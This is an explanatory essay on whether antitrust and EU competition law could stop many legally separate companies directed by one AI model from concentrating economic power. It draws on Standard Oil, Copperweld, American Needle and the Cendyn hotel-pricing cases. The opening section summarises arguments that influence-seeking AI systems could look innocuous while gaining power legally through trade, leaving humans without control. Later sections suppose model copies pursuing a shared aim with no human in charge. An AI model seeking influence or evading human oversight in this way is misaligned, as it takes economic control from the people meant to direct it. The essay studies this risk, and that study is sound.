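# Competition law as a check on economic concentration directed by AI

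## The question and the legal tools

Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, governs agreements between firms, mergers, and the conduct of firms with market power. Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so is unprofitable. The main US statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. In the European Union, the rules are in Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and in the Merger Regulation of 2004. The drafters of these laws had in mind firms that people own and run. It is unclear how far the rules apply when one AI system, or copies of one model, makes all the decisions for many legally separate companies, and the group grows rich without any single company looking large.

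The concern behind that question is that an AI system could gain power by trading. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that training favours systems that score well, and that a system seeking influence will score well because good performance gets it more influence. He expected such systems to look innocuous early on and to sell useful services that make money for themselves and their owners. He thought humans could lose control without any violence if the systems "operate legally". Commenting on the essay, Wei Dai argued that AI-managed companies would gain by merging because AIs avoid the coordination costs that humans bear, and that while some countries might forbid this, others would let one AI run their whole economy to get ahead. Christiano replied that this would compound his own scenario. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual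 Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives are enough to erode human influence over the economy and the state, even without a hostile system.

Defences against cyberattack or engineered disease would not stop a company directed by AI from undercutting its rivals and then buying them. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated his case for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024), in *d/acc closing panel*, spoke at a one-day summit on the idea. Its themes were security for cryptographic systems, public epistemics, biodefence, neurotechnology and longevity, decentralised AI, and physical resilience. Decentralised AI comes closest to addressing economic concentration, but many owners each running a copy of the same model would already look decentralised. The worry about concentration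 rests on reasoning about incentives, not on any observed case. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.

### Forty companies, one model

Suppose forty companies are separate legal persons, each with its own accounts and registered directors, but all of them follow one AI model's decisions on prices, hiring and investment. Twenty of them each have 5% of the same market, so together they supply all of it. The other twenty each have 5% of a different market, where their rivals have no connection to the model.

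The example has three versions:

- One person or holding company owns all forty.
- Forty unrelated owners each license the model and run their own copy of it (a copy is one running session, with its own instructions), and the copies do not communicate.
- No human is in charge of any of the companies, and the copies pursue a shared aim.

Customers could face the same prices in all three, but the legal position differs a good deal. Competition law depends on ownership, communication and purchases of companies, and hardly at all on whether the same software made the decisions.

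### Agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy ...". A plaintiff must prove that separate firms reached an agreement, or meeting of minds, and that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. When competitors agree to fix prices, courts hold the agreement illegal without examining its effects. For most other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Rivals that keep prices high merely by watching and responding to one another, which economists call tacit collusion, do not violate Section 1.

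Article 101 is broader. It prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation without agreeing on terms. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the acting head of the European Commission's competition department stressed that the Commission can bring a case over pricing algorithms based on a concerted practice or an exchange of information, without a formal agreement. Such a case still presupposes some contact, direct or through an intermediary. In the second version of the example, the copies have no contact with each other, and any coordination comes from their identical weights.

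American firms currently have little official guidance on when collaboration with competitors is lawful. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject at the end of the previous administration, and on 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. The topics include algorithmic pricing and data sharing.

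### Acquisitions

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids one company to acquire the shares or assets of another where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government can stop a deal based on probable harm, before anyone has paid a higher price. The statute also ties the effect to a "line of commerce" and a "section of the country", so every merger case begins with an argument about how to define the market.

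The EU Merger Regulation applies when control of a company changes hands on a lasting basis. Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over the company. The Commission must then show that the deal would significantly impede effective competition. The merging firms need not be rivals. Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* reports that on 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's ban on Booking's purchase of a flight-booking agency, although the two businesses did not overlap. The court accepted that a deal can be unlawful if it "consolidates and perpetuates" competition that is already weak. Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) describes a similar US case under Section 7 from October 2026. The FTC let the advertising group Publicis buy the data company LiveRamp only on condition that it keep serving rival agencies on neutral terms.

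Like the companies in these two cases, the twenty companies scattered over twenty markets do not compete with one another. But in both cases the authorities could point to a company that already had a strong position. Booking held 60 to 70% of hotel bookings through online agencies, and LiveRamp was the leading firm in its line of business. The same reasoning is hard to apply to a company with 5% of its market, because it has no strong position to reinforce.

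Section 7 and the Merger Regulation also do not apply where there is no acquisition. An owner who founds forty companies and lets them grow has not made one, and on the face of it, a business that takes out a software licence has not either.

### Dominance

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it an offence to monopolise, or to attempt or conspire to monopolise, any part of trade. Since *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the courts have required both monopoly power in a relevant market and the wilful acquisition or maintenance of that power, which the Supreme Court distinguished from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A firm may therefore lawfully become a monopolist by being better than its rivals. This poses a difficulty here because Christiano described an AI system that wins customers in that way.

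Article 102 prohibits "any abuse by one or more undertakings of a dominant position", an undertaking being roughly a firm. The Commission adopted new guidelines on the article on 3 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abuse Of Dominance*, dominance is likely above a 50% market share and unlikely below 40%. The Commission must also show abuse. Mondaq's *Adoption Of The Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuses Under Article 102 TFEU* explains that, for conduct that shuts out rivals, the Commission must generally show with concrete evidence that the conduct departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding them. It does not have to prove actual exclusion or direct harm to consumers.

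The words "one or more" in Article 102 allow for collective dominance, a dominant position that several legally separate firms hold together. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that it has rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination between such firms, and that algorithms may make such coordination possible in more complex markets than before.

### How consumer harm became the usual test

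American judges did not always look for harm to consumers. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that Congress had regarded great industrial consolidations as undesirable whatever their economic results. In *Von's Grocery* (1966), the Supreme Court stopped a merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains with a combined 7.5% of the city's grocery sales. Under that precedent, two of the companies in the example could hardly have merged.

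Lawyers and economists of the Chicago school criticised such rulings for protecting small competitors at consumers' expense. Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) made the best-known version of this criticism, arguing that consumer welfare was the law's only legitimate aim. A year later, in *Reiter v. Sonotone*, the Supreme Court quoted Bork and called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription". Most modern American cases therefore depend on whether prices rise or whether output, quality or innovation falls. Enforcers use similar language. In an October 2026 speech summarised by Greenberg Traurig, Stephanie Greco of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division said that mergers are more often good for competition than bad, and promised action against those likely to raise prices or degrade quality.

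The older concern persists. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) includes among the justifications for antitrust the view that large firms and their rich owners are politically dangerous because they can influence government. This justification is the closest to the worry about AI, but it is also the hardest for a plaintiff to use in an American court.

A recent dismissal suggests why. Michigan sued four oil companies and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1979 to hold back renewable energy. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the federal court found most of the alleged harms, including higher insurance costs and falling property values, too indirect to count. The court accepted that energy overcharges could count, but found the chain of causes back to 1979 too remote. Loss of human influence over the economy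 would be a much more indirect harm than higher insurance costs.

Settlements do sometimes address wider concerns. Skadden notes that when twelve states challenged Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, they alleged harm in specific film and cable markets, but their settlement included an independent editorial board for CBS and CNN.

European law leaves somewhat more room. In its press release on the new guidelines, *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), the European Commission objects to exclusion because it denies competitors a fair chance, which the Commission says in turn harms innovation and choice.

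### Measuring concentration

Merger authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). It is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the results (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly.

If a court treats the first twenty companies as separate firms, their market has an HHI of 20 × 5² = 500, which is very low. If it treats them as one firm, the HHI is 100² = 10,000, with no change in prices or products.

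By contrast, each of the other twenty adds 5² = 25 to the index of its own market, whether or not a single owner or model controls them all. The HHI is calculated for one market at a time, so it doesn't capture a small position held in each of twenty markets.

The current American thresholds come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume a merger unlawful if it leaves the market with an HHI above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100. They also presume it unlawful if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the HHI rises by more than 100. The merging firms can rebut either presumption. Suppose now that one buyer collects the first twenty companies one at a time:

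| Companies in the buyer's hands | Combined share | HHI of the market | Rise from the latest purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | – |
| 2 | 10% | 550 | 50 |
| 6 | 30% | 1,250 | 250 |
| 7 | 35% | 1,550 | 300 |
| 8 | 40% | 1,900 | 350 |
| 20 | 100% | 10,000 | 950 |

The seventh company triggers the presumption based on share and the eighth triggers the one based on the HHI. Under the 2010 guidelines, which set the line at an HHI of 2,500 and a rise of 200, the HHI presumption would not have applied until the tenth. The agencies may also examine a series of purchases as a whole, so even the first six could be challenged.

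They may go unnoticed, however, because a separate set of thresholds decides which deals the parties must report in advance. *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds For HSR Act Filings And Interlocking Directorates Violations* (Sokler, 2026) puts the lower threshold at $133.9 million and the upper one at $535.5 million. Between the two, many deals are reportable only if the companies involved are large enough; above the upper one, their size no longer matters. A buyer of small companies could get well past 30% of a small market without filing anything, although Section 7 would still apply to each purchase.

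The HHI thresholds remain in force. Ferguson's *Merger Guidelines* (2025), a memorandum he wrote as FTC chairman on 18 February 2025, told staff to use the 2023 guidelines until the agencies adopt any revision. Fortes's *US FTC, DOJ will continue to use 2023 merger guidelines in investigations* (2025) reported a matching instruction at the Justice Department the same day. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), reviewing the third quarter of 2026, still treats the guidelines as the agencies' working rules. Some critics want the guidelines withdrawn, and Reason's *Meet the New FTC* complains that they abandon consumer welfare for an outdated reliance on market shares.

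Merger guidelines do not bind judges. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts had cited the 2023 guidelines almost entirely for propositions also found in earlier editions, most prominently the presumption against mergers in concentrated markets. The European Commission's new merger guidelines were still in draft in September 2026, and Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the Commission meant to finish them by the end of the year.

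### Four questions

What any of these tools can do about the forty companies depends on four questions.

The legal analysis depends on whether the companies count as one firm or several. Counting them as one raises the first market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index from 500 to 10,000. If a court treats the companies as a single economic entity, meaning several legal persons under one will, it opens the way to a dominance case but rules out a case under Section 1, because a firm cannot conspire with itself.

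If the companies are separate, Section 1 requires an agreement, or "meeting of minds", among them. It is not obvious that forty owners who have never heard of each other have one, and in the third version there may be no humans who could make one.

The EU Merger Regulation applies when control of a company changes, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies when there is an acquisition. The supplier of an AI model that makes all of a company's decisions may hold no shares in that company, so it is unclear whether the supplier controls it in the legal sense.

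To show harm in a defined market, a plaintiff could look for high prices in the market that the first twenty companies jointly supply. The other twenty each have a 5% share of their own market, and their customers may be paying less than before if the model runs the companies well.

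## When separate companies count as one: Standard Oil to American Needle

Congress passed the Sherman Act partly in response to an arrangement that resembled the forty-company example. During the 1870s John D. Rockefeller and his partners in the Standard Oil Company of Ohio acquired shares in other oil companies and had individuals, including Henry Flagler and Rockefeller's brother William, hold them as trustees. A reference article from EBSCO describes the company's growth in these years as somewhat haphazard. To put the system in order, the partners made a preliminary trust agreement in April 1879, and on 2 January 1882 forty-one stockholders and three trustees signed the agreement that created the Standard Oil Trust (Kotani 1998, *The Growth and Reorganization of Refining Capacity*).

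Under that agreement, the owners of some forty companies handed their stock to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates. As stockholders, the trustees chose each company's directors. Each certificate paid a share of the whole group's profits, so a man who had owned one refinery no longer had any reason to prefer its sales to another's. The companies kept their own charters and boards, and none had to buy another. According to EBSCO, using trustees also let Standard's officials, including Rockefeller, deny under oath that the company owned or controlled certain assets, since on a strict reading of the law the trustees acted for the stockholders and not for the company.

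But the trust depended on a written agreement. *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter of Ida Tarbell's history of the company available from Observatory, describes Rockefeller admitting on the witness stand in Buffalo that the trust existed, while his lawyers seemed to be hiding its terms. Investigators obtained the text in 1888, and Ohio's attorney general built a lawsuit on it. In *State v. Standard Oil* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court rejected the defence that only the stockholders, and not the company, had signed the agreement.

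Anyone who read the Standard Oil trust agreement could see who was in charge. Forty companies that run on one AI model might have no such document. If each owner has a separate licence that doesn't mention the other thirty-nine companies, an investigator has much less evidence. If the copies of the model pursue a shared aim without human direction, that aim may not be written down anywhere.

Congress had the oil trust and its imitators in mind in 1890, which is why Section 1 mentions a combination "in the form of trust or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" extended the ban beyond trusts, which proved useful when Standard Oil changed its legal form. The partners dissolved the trust in 1892, and in 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey took over the shares as a holding company.

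In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld an order breaking up that holding company. The order required it to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. The trustees had used the same method to wind up the trust. A form from that time, reproduced by PageTutor, gives Rockefeller 256,854/972,500 of the trustees' shares in each company, or about 26%. Proportional distribution removed the common parent but left the same people owning all the companies.

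A court could break up forty companies with a single owner by ordering their sale to forty unrelated buyers, which would produce the version of the example with forty owners. But the buyers could keep using the same AI model, and the twenty companies that supply one market might go on charging the same prices.

Standard Oil's size was also obvious from ordinary measures, without any theory of common direction. Kotani puts independent refiners' share of capacity at 9% in 1881 and 23% in 1884. The twenty companies spread across twenty markets would not stand out in this way.

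### A parent cannot conspire with its subsidiary

As businesses commonly came to be organised as groups of companies under one parent, courts had to decide whether a decision inside such a group could be an illegal agreement between its members. In *United States v. Yellow Cab* (1947), which concerned taxi companies in four cities under one controlling shareholder, the U.S. Supreme Court said that affiliated companies could conspire as readily as independent ones. Later cases repeated the idea without much analysis, until the Court rejected it for parents and their wholly owned subsidiaries in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984).

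Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal manager started a competing business, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the firm that had agreed to supply his tubing mill. The supplier withdrew two days later, and the new business opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired against the new business and awarded it about $2.5 million, which the judge trebled under antitrust law. The jury cleared the supplier, so the only conspirators it found were a parent company and its subsidiary.

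The Court reversed by five votes to three. Chief Justice Burger explained that Section 1 treats agreements harshly because they suddenly commit resources that had served different interests to a common purpose. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, he wrote, have "a complete unity of interest" from the start, like a team of horses under a single driver.

The lower courts had looked at whether the two companies were separate in practice, with their own managers, offices, clients and bank accounts. The Supreme Court considered this irrelevant because the parent could take full control whenever it liked. If one person owned all forty companies, the same reasoning would apply to their separate accounts and registered directors.

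The Court conceded that its reading left a "gap". A single firm with the market power of two can restrain trade just as much as the two could by agreement, yet Section 1 does not apply to it. Burger considered the remaining law adequate because the government can challenge the original acquisition under Section 1 or Section 7, and can later use Section 2 and the Federal Trade Commission Act. The case itself casts some doubt on that view, since Independence Tube had dropped its monopolisation claim before trial and had no antitrust claim left once the Court rejected the conspiracy claim.

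Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, said the campaign against the new competitor had little to do with running a corporate group efficiently. He also took the many references to trusts in the 1890 debates as evidence that Congress meant Section 1 to govern affiliated companies. The majority replied that those passages concerned combinations created to restrain trade, and quoted Senator Sherman's assurance that he was not targeting "the lawful and useful combination".

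The ruling has two limits that matter for the forty companies. The Court did not decide how it applies when a parent owns only part of a subsidiary. The Court also reinterpreted *Yellow Cab* as a case about unlawful purchases, and confirmed that a pattern of acquisitions can itself be an illegal combination under Section 1. An owner who assembled the companies by buying competitors is therefore more exposed to liability than one who founded them.

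### Thirty-two teams and one licensing company

Lindsay (2019), in *American Needle Ten Years Later*, describes the next major case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), as the converse of the earlier ones. It concerned a single company that turned out to have thirty-two decision-makers, whereas in the earlier cases several companies had turned out to share one.

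The 32 teams of the National Football League each own their name, colours and logo. In 1963 they formed a joint company, National Football League Properties (NFLP), to license these to makers of caps and shirts. For decades NFLP licensed several manufacturers at once. In December 2000 the teams authorised exclusive licences. NFLP then gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence for headwear, and American Needle, a rival hat maker, lost its licence. American Needle sued under Section 1. The league argued that it and its teams were a single entity for licensing purposes and so could not conspire with each other. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

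Justice Stevens, who had dissented in 1984, wrote the opinion. He built it out of *Copperweld*'s own language, and its test runs roughly as follows:

1. The court sets legal form aside. Separate incorporation does not prove that companies are separate, and a joint venture does not prove that its members are one.
2. It finds out who actually makes the decision in dispute. NFLP had its own management, but the teams controlled its licensing decisions.
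3. It asks whether those decision-makers have separate economic interests. The teams shared most of NFLP's revenue equally, but each also had an interest in the profits from its own trademarks.
4. It asks whether the arrangement "deprives the marketplace of independent centers of decisionmaking", and so of actual or potential competition. A hat maker could otherwise have played the New Orleans Saints off against the Indianapolis Colts.
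5. If the answer is yes, Section 1 applies. Only then does the court consider whether the restraint is unreasonable.

The teams argued that NFLP was the "single driver" from *Copperweld*. Stevens answered that members of a cartel also have a common interest, at the expense of everyone outside it. The teams also argued that none of them can produce a football game alone. Stevens replied that a nut is useless without a bolt, yet an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers still falls under Section 1. The need to cooperate might justify an agreement at the last step of the analysis, but it does not exempt the agreement from Section 1.

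The U.S. Department of Justice had suggested a middle position in its brief, *American Needle, Inc. v. NFL*, asking whether the league, the teams and NFLP had functioned as a single entity in these particular decisions. In the department's view, firms that had effectively merged one part of their business could count as one for that part, so long as the restraint did not significantly affect competition outside it. Companies that have handed their pricing to one system would find this argument attractive. The Court did not rule on it, but observed that the teams would fail the test because they still owned their trademarks and could go back to licensing them separately.

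In *United States v. Citizens & Southern National Bank* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered banks under common direction with very little common ownership. Georgia restricted city banks from opening suburban branches, and Citizens & Southern, an Atlanta bank, got round the restriction by sponsoring suburban banks in which its holding company held only 5% of the stock. Friendly parties held much of the rest. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that six of these banks had their own offices and boards, but that Citizens & Southern had run them as branches almost from the beginning. The Court did not require them to compete under Section 1 because, as *American Needle* later summarised the case, nobody had set them up as competitors.

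### The European undertaking

EU competition law applies to "undertakings". In *Höfner* (1991), a case about a public employment agency, the Court of Justice held that the term covers every entity engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal status or how it gets its money (official summary, reproduced by Lexploria). The definition does not require a human manager, so a company directed entirely by an AI system would qualify if it sold goods or services.

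Several legal persons can also form one undertaking. The main authority is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). Companies in the Akzo Nobel group had joined a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The European Commission fined them €20.99 million and held the parent company jointly liable, although it had not taken part. The Court upheld this. A parent is liable for the conduct of a subsidiary that follows its instructions in all material respects and does not decide independently how to act on the market. When the parent owns all the shares, the Commission may presume that it exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary unless the parent proves otherwise. Courts consider every relevant economic, organisational and legal link between the companies, and the Court declined to give a complete list.

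Treating companies as one undertaking can raise the maximum fine, which is 10% of the undertaking's total turnover in the preceding year. If each of the forty companies had a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €10 million for one company alone and €400 million for all forty as one undertaking.

A subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's infringement. The Spanish company Sumal bought two trucks from a Daimler subsidiary between 1997 and 1999, and the Commission later found that Daimler had taken part in a truck cartel. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) explains that a victim may claim compensation from the subsidiary if it proves that parent and subsidiary formed an economic unit at the time. Stibbe's *Landmark ECJ ruling* adds that the subsidiary's business must have a specific link to the infringement, for instance because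 it sells the products that the cartel concerned. Common control alone would therefore not make a company in an unrelated market liable for a cartel in the market that the first twenty supply.

American law has no such general rule. Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case* points out that in the United States a parent company is presumed to be separate from its subsidiaries and not liable for what they do. An American court can treat a corporate group as one firm when deciding whether its members conspired, but as separate companies when deciding which of them must pay.

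US and EU law agree on conspiracy itself. The Court of Justice held in *Viho* (1996) that Article 101 does not apply to arrangements between a parent and subsidiaries that have no real autonomy, because together they form a single undertaking.

### One firm or many

Anyone who wants to bring a case must therefore choose between treating the companies as one firm, which rules out using the ban on agreements, and treating them as separate firms, which requires proving an agreement or, in the EU, at least a concerted practice.

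| Version of the example | One firm or many? | What remains available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner for all forty | One | Merger rules for any companies the owner bought; dominance rules in the market that twenty of them supply |
| Forty owners, copies that do not communicate | Many | The ban on agreements, if someone can prove an agreement |
| No human in charge, copies with a shared aim | Unsettled | Dominance rules if one; the ban on agreements if many |

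The twenty companies in the shared market are easiest to classify if they have a single owner. *Copperweld* dealt with a parent and a subsidiary, but lower courts have generally extended it to sister companies, and under *Akzo Nobel* the Commission could presume decisive influence from complete ownership. The companies could then agree openly on one price without breaking Section 1 or Article 101.

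The rules on dominance would still apply to them, since together they hold the entire market. But Section 2 does not forbid a monopolist from charging high prices. An owner who had founded the companies and won customers with better products would have a good defence. Article 102 lists unfair prices among its examples of abuse, so the Commission has an argument that American enforcers lack.

Treating the twenty companies in different markets as one firm changes very little. Their common owner's wealth from many markets is not in itself market power in any one of them, though a rival might complain that the owner is rich enough to outlast it.

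With forty unrelated owners, the companies are separate under either system. Each owner takes the profits and bears the losses of one company, and no owner can tell another what to do. The companies are therefore capable of conspiring, but this does not show that they have conspired.

### A shared model without a shared owner

There is a serious argument that the model itself could make the forty unrelated companies one firm. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that substance matters more than form, and Section 1 protects independent centres of decision-making. If one model decides prices, hiring and investment for every company, it is hard to identify forty such centres. Citizens & Southern ran its suburban banks as branches with only a 5% stake in each. The argument may be stronger still in European law, because the list of relevant links in *Akzo Nobel* is open-ended. The lower court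 in that case described an undertaking as a unitary organisation of "personal, tangible and intangible elements" with a long-term economic aim, and a model's weights are an intangible element.

The argument against counting the companies as one is stronger. In *Copperweld* the subsidiary acted for the benefit of its parent, which could take over at any moment. A software supplier that receives a licence fee doesn't receive the companies' profits and can't take them over, and an owner who dislikes the model's decisions can replace it. Citizens & Southern had a small stake in its banks, friendly shareholders and close oversight. In *Akzo Nobel* the instructions came from the parent, whereas here each owner instructs its own copy. The copies' identical weights don't help the case for counting the companies as one. Stevens wrote in *American Needle* that the question is not whether the parties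 seem like one firm "in any metaphysical sense", which suggests that a court would care little whether forty copies are one mind.

A plaintiff would seldom want to prove that separate companies are a single entity. In American Needle, the football league claimed to be one because success would have ended the Section 1 case against it. Companies accused of fixing prices through a common model would have the same reason to claim it.

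The plaintiff would do better to argue that the companies are separate and the model is their instrument. In *United States v. Sealy* (1967), mattress makers controlled the company that licensed the Sealy trademark to them and restricted each to a territory. The Supreme Court treated that company as an instrument of the mattress makers. Stevens relied on the case in *American Needle* and remarked that a joint venture with a single management is generally a better way to run a cartel, because members are less likely to defect from the agreement. A model that sets all twenty prices could have the same effect.

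But the mattress makers controlled Sealy, and the football teams controlled NFLP. In each case, the competitors had agreed with one another to act through a joint body. Forty licensees that have never heard of each other have agreed only with their supplier. To prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner, an American plaintiff must also show that the competitors agreed with one another. A shared model without shared ownership would therefore probably satisfy neither doctrine without further evidence, such as proof that each owner had signed up because the others would.

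Companies with no human in charge, run by copies with a shared aim, are harder to classify, even leaving aside whom a plaintiff could sue. Their shared aim could support treating them either as one company or as conspirators. In *Copperweld*, the Court reasoned that a parent and its subsidiary cannot conspire because they have a unity of purpose. But the same opinion repeats the definition of an agreement from *American Tobacco* (1946), under which a court may find one where the conspirators had "a unity of purpose or a common design and understanding".

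The choice between the two might depend on the companies' history. If they had once competed under human managers and then came under the control of copies with a common aim, resources that had served different interests would suddenly serve the same one. The Supreme Court gave that as the reason for Section 1 in *Copperweld*. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a court that a shared aim inside the software counts as an agreement between the companies, but the loss of competition would be plain. If the model had founded all forty companies itself, they would never have had separate interests to join. They would be more like the suburban banks that nobody had set up as competitors, and if the model had bought no existing company, there would be no merger to challenge either.

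## The hotel pricing software lawsuits

Guests of American casino hotels have brought two lawsuits over an arrangement much like the second version of the forty-company example, in which competitors with separate owners license the same software. Both suits are about products made by the company Cendyn. On 15 August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. On 29 July 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, the Third Circuit's appeals court revived a complaint about hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey.

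Neither court decided whether any hotel had fixed prices. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. If they would, the case moves to discovery, where the plaintiffs can demand documents and question witnesses. The courts therefore took their descriptions of the software from the guests' complaints, and no trial has tested those descriptions.

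### What the software does

A company called Rainmaker developed the software, and Cendyn bought Rainmaker in 2019. The main product, GuestREV, recommends prices for individual rooms. GroupREV does the same for group bookings, and REVCaster collected the prices that rival hotels published. In the guests' account, GuestREV works as follows:

1. The hotel's systems continuously send GuestREV the hotel's current prices and occupancy, including data that the hotel does not publish.
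2. The software forecasts demand and calculates the most profitable rate.
3. It sends the hotel a recommendation at least once a day. On the "autopilot" setting, the new rate goes straight into the hotel's booking system.
4. An employee who disagrees can enter a different price, but only with special permission in the software.

Both groups of plaintiffs say that Cendyn claims its clients accept 90% of its recommendations. That is a marketing figure, and the Ninth Circuit noted that it had no record of how often the Las Vegas hotels accepted them. The Atlantic City guests also allege that Cendyn told hotels to override a price only in "need and extreme circumstances", and that it scored each hotel on how often it overrode prices.

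The complaints differ most over the second step. The Atlantic City guests alleged that the algorithm processes each hotel's confidential data together with that of its competitors. The Las Vegas guests said that hotels gave Cendyn confidential data but did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another.

### Hub, spokes and rim

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, each competitor (a spoke) has an agreement with a common partner (the hub). American courts usually judge these agreements by their effects, but they condemn price-fixing among the spokes outright. To prove such price-fixing, the plaintiff must show that the spokes also have an agreement with one another (the rim).

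A court can find that competitors made an agreement even if they never met. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same minimum ticket price on cinemas that showed its films after their first run. Every letter named all eight recipients. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could infer an agreement among the distributors, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that it would lose business if it alone complied.

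Most plaintiffs do not have such a letter. They usually start from parallel conduct, in which competitors acted the same way at about the same time. This is not enough by itself, since firms facing the same conditions may make the same choice independently. The plaintiff must add "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement a better explanation than independent choice. The Third Circuit recognises at least three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, and traditional signs of conspiracy such as an exchange of assurances.

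### Las Vegas: many licences and no rim

Richard Gibson and Roberto Manzo, who regularly stayed on the Strip, sued Cendyn and several hotel companies, including Caesars, Wynn and Treasure Island. They made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. First, they alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in which the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its prices. Second, they challenged the licences themselves, alleging that together these had pushed up room prices. This claim did not depend on any dealings between the hotels. The trial court rejected both claims. *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (Inside Class Actions, 2025) summarises its rulings.

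On appeal the guests dropped the conspiracy claim. Its obvious weakness was that the hotels had adopted the software over about ten years, starting with Caesars in 2004, which does not look like a joint decision. But dropping the claim meant that the Ninth Circuit had to assume there was no agreement among the hotels.

Judge Carlos Bea accepted that each licence was an agreement under Section 1, but he found no restraint of trade in the market for hotel rooms. The licences were not agreements between competitors, because Cendyn does not rent out rooms. He also did not think Cendyn was above the hotels in a supply chain, the way a manufacturer is above a shop, because pricing software does not go into making a hotel room. He compared Cendyn to a hotel's tax adviser and called the licence an "ordinary sales contract". He took that phrase from the antitrust treatise that Herbert Hovenkamp co-wrote,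 though Hovenkamp has also described algorithms as possible cartel managers.

Bea then considered whether the licences had weakened the hotels' incentive to compete. If several hotels buy the same market research and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late checkout, but each still wants to win customers from the others. He thought the same was true of hotels that bought the same pricing advice. The hotels could also still compete under the licences, because they could reject any recommendation and use other software as well.

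The guests cited a 1960 case in which the same court upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association for circulating a price list that no dealer had to follow. Bea replied that those dealers had agreed with one another to use the list as a starting point. He also refused to consider the licences "in the aggregate", reasoning that if no single licence harmed competition, antitrust law gave him no way to assess their combined effect.

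That last step is open to question, because the feared harm from shared pricing software comes from the number of firms using it. A clever pricing program makes one hotel a stronger competitor, but when all the hotels use it, one method may set prices across the whole market. Courts do count a supplier's contracts together in some other settings. In *Standard Oil Co. of California v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court condemned one company's exclusive contracts with thousands of petrol stations based on the share of the market they covered together. The market research example is also imperfect, since a study leaves each hotel to decide what to charge.

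Bea warned that if firms could be sued merely because they used the same supplier and their prices then rose, a hotel might have to defend its room rates in court because it had hired the same painter as a competitor. Firms would also have to avoid the best adviser in their field once a competitor had hired it.

The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which wanted the full court to rehear the case, argued that the judges had wrongly presumed that a licence for pricing software cannot restrain trade. The Justice Department had supported the guests in October 2024, when it told the court that an algorithm could be unlawful even if it set only "starting points" for prices, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The court refused a rehearing on 11 December 2025, according to the same docket page. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026, according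 to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, but this does not mean that it endorsed the lower court's decision.

Three footnotes in the opinion limit its reach. Bea wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information among the licensees. Hotels that agreed among themselves to follow non-binding advice would still be liable. He did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party.

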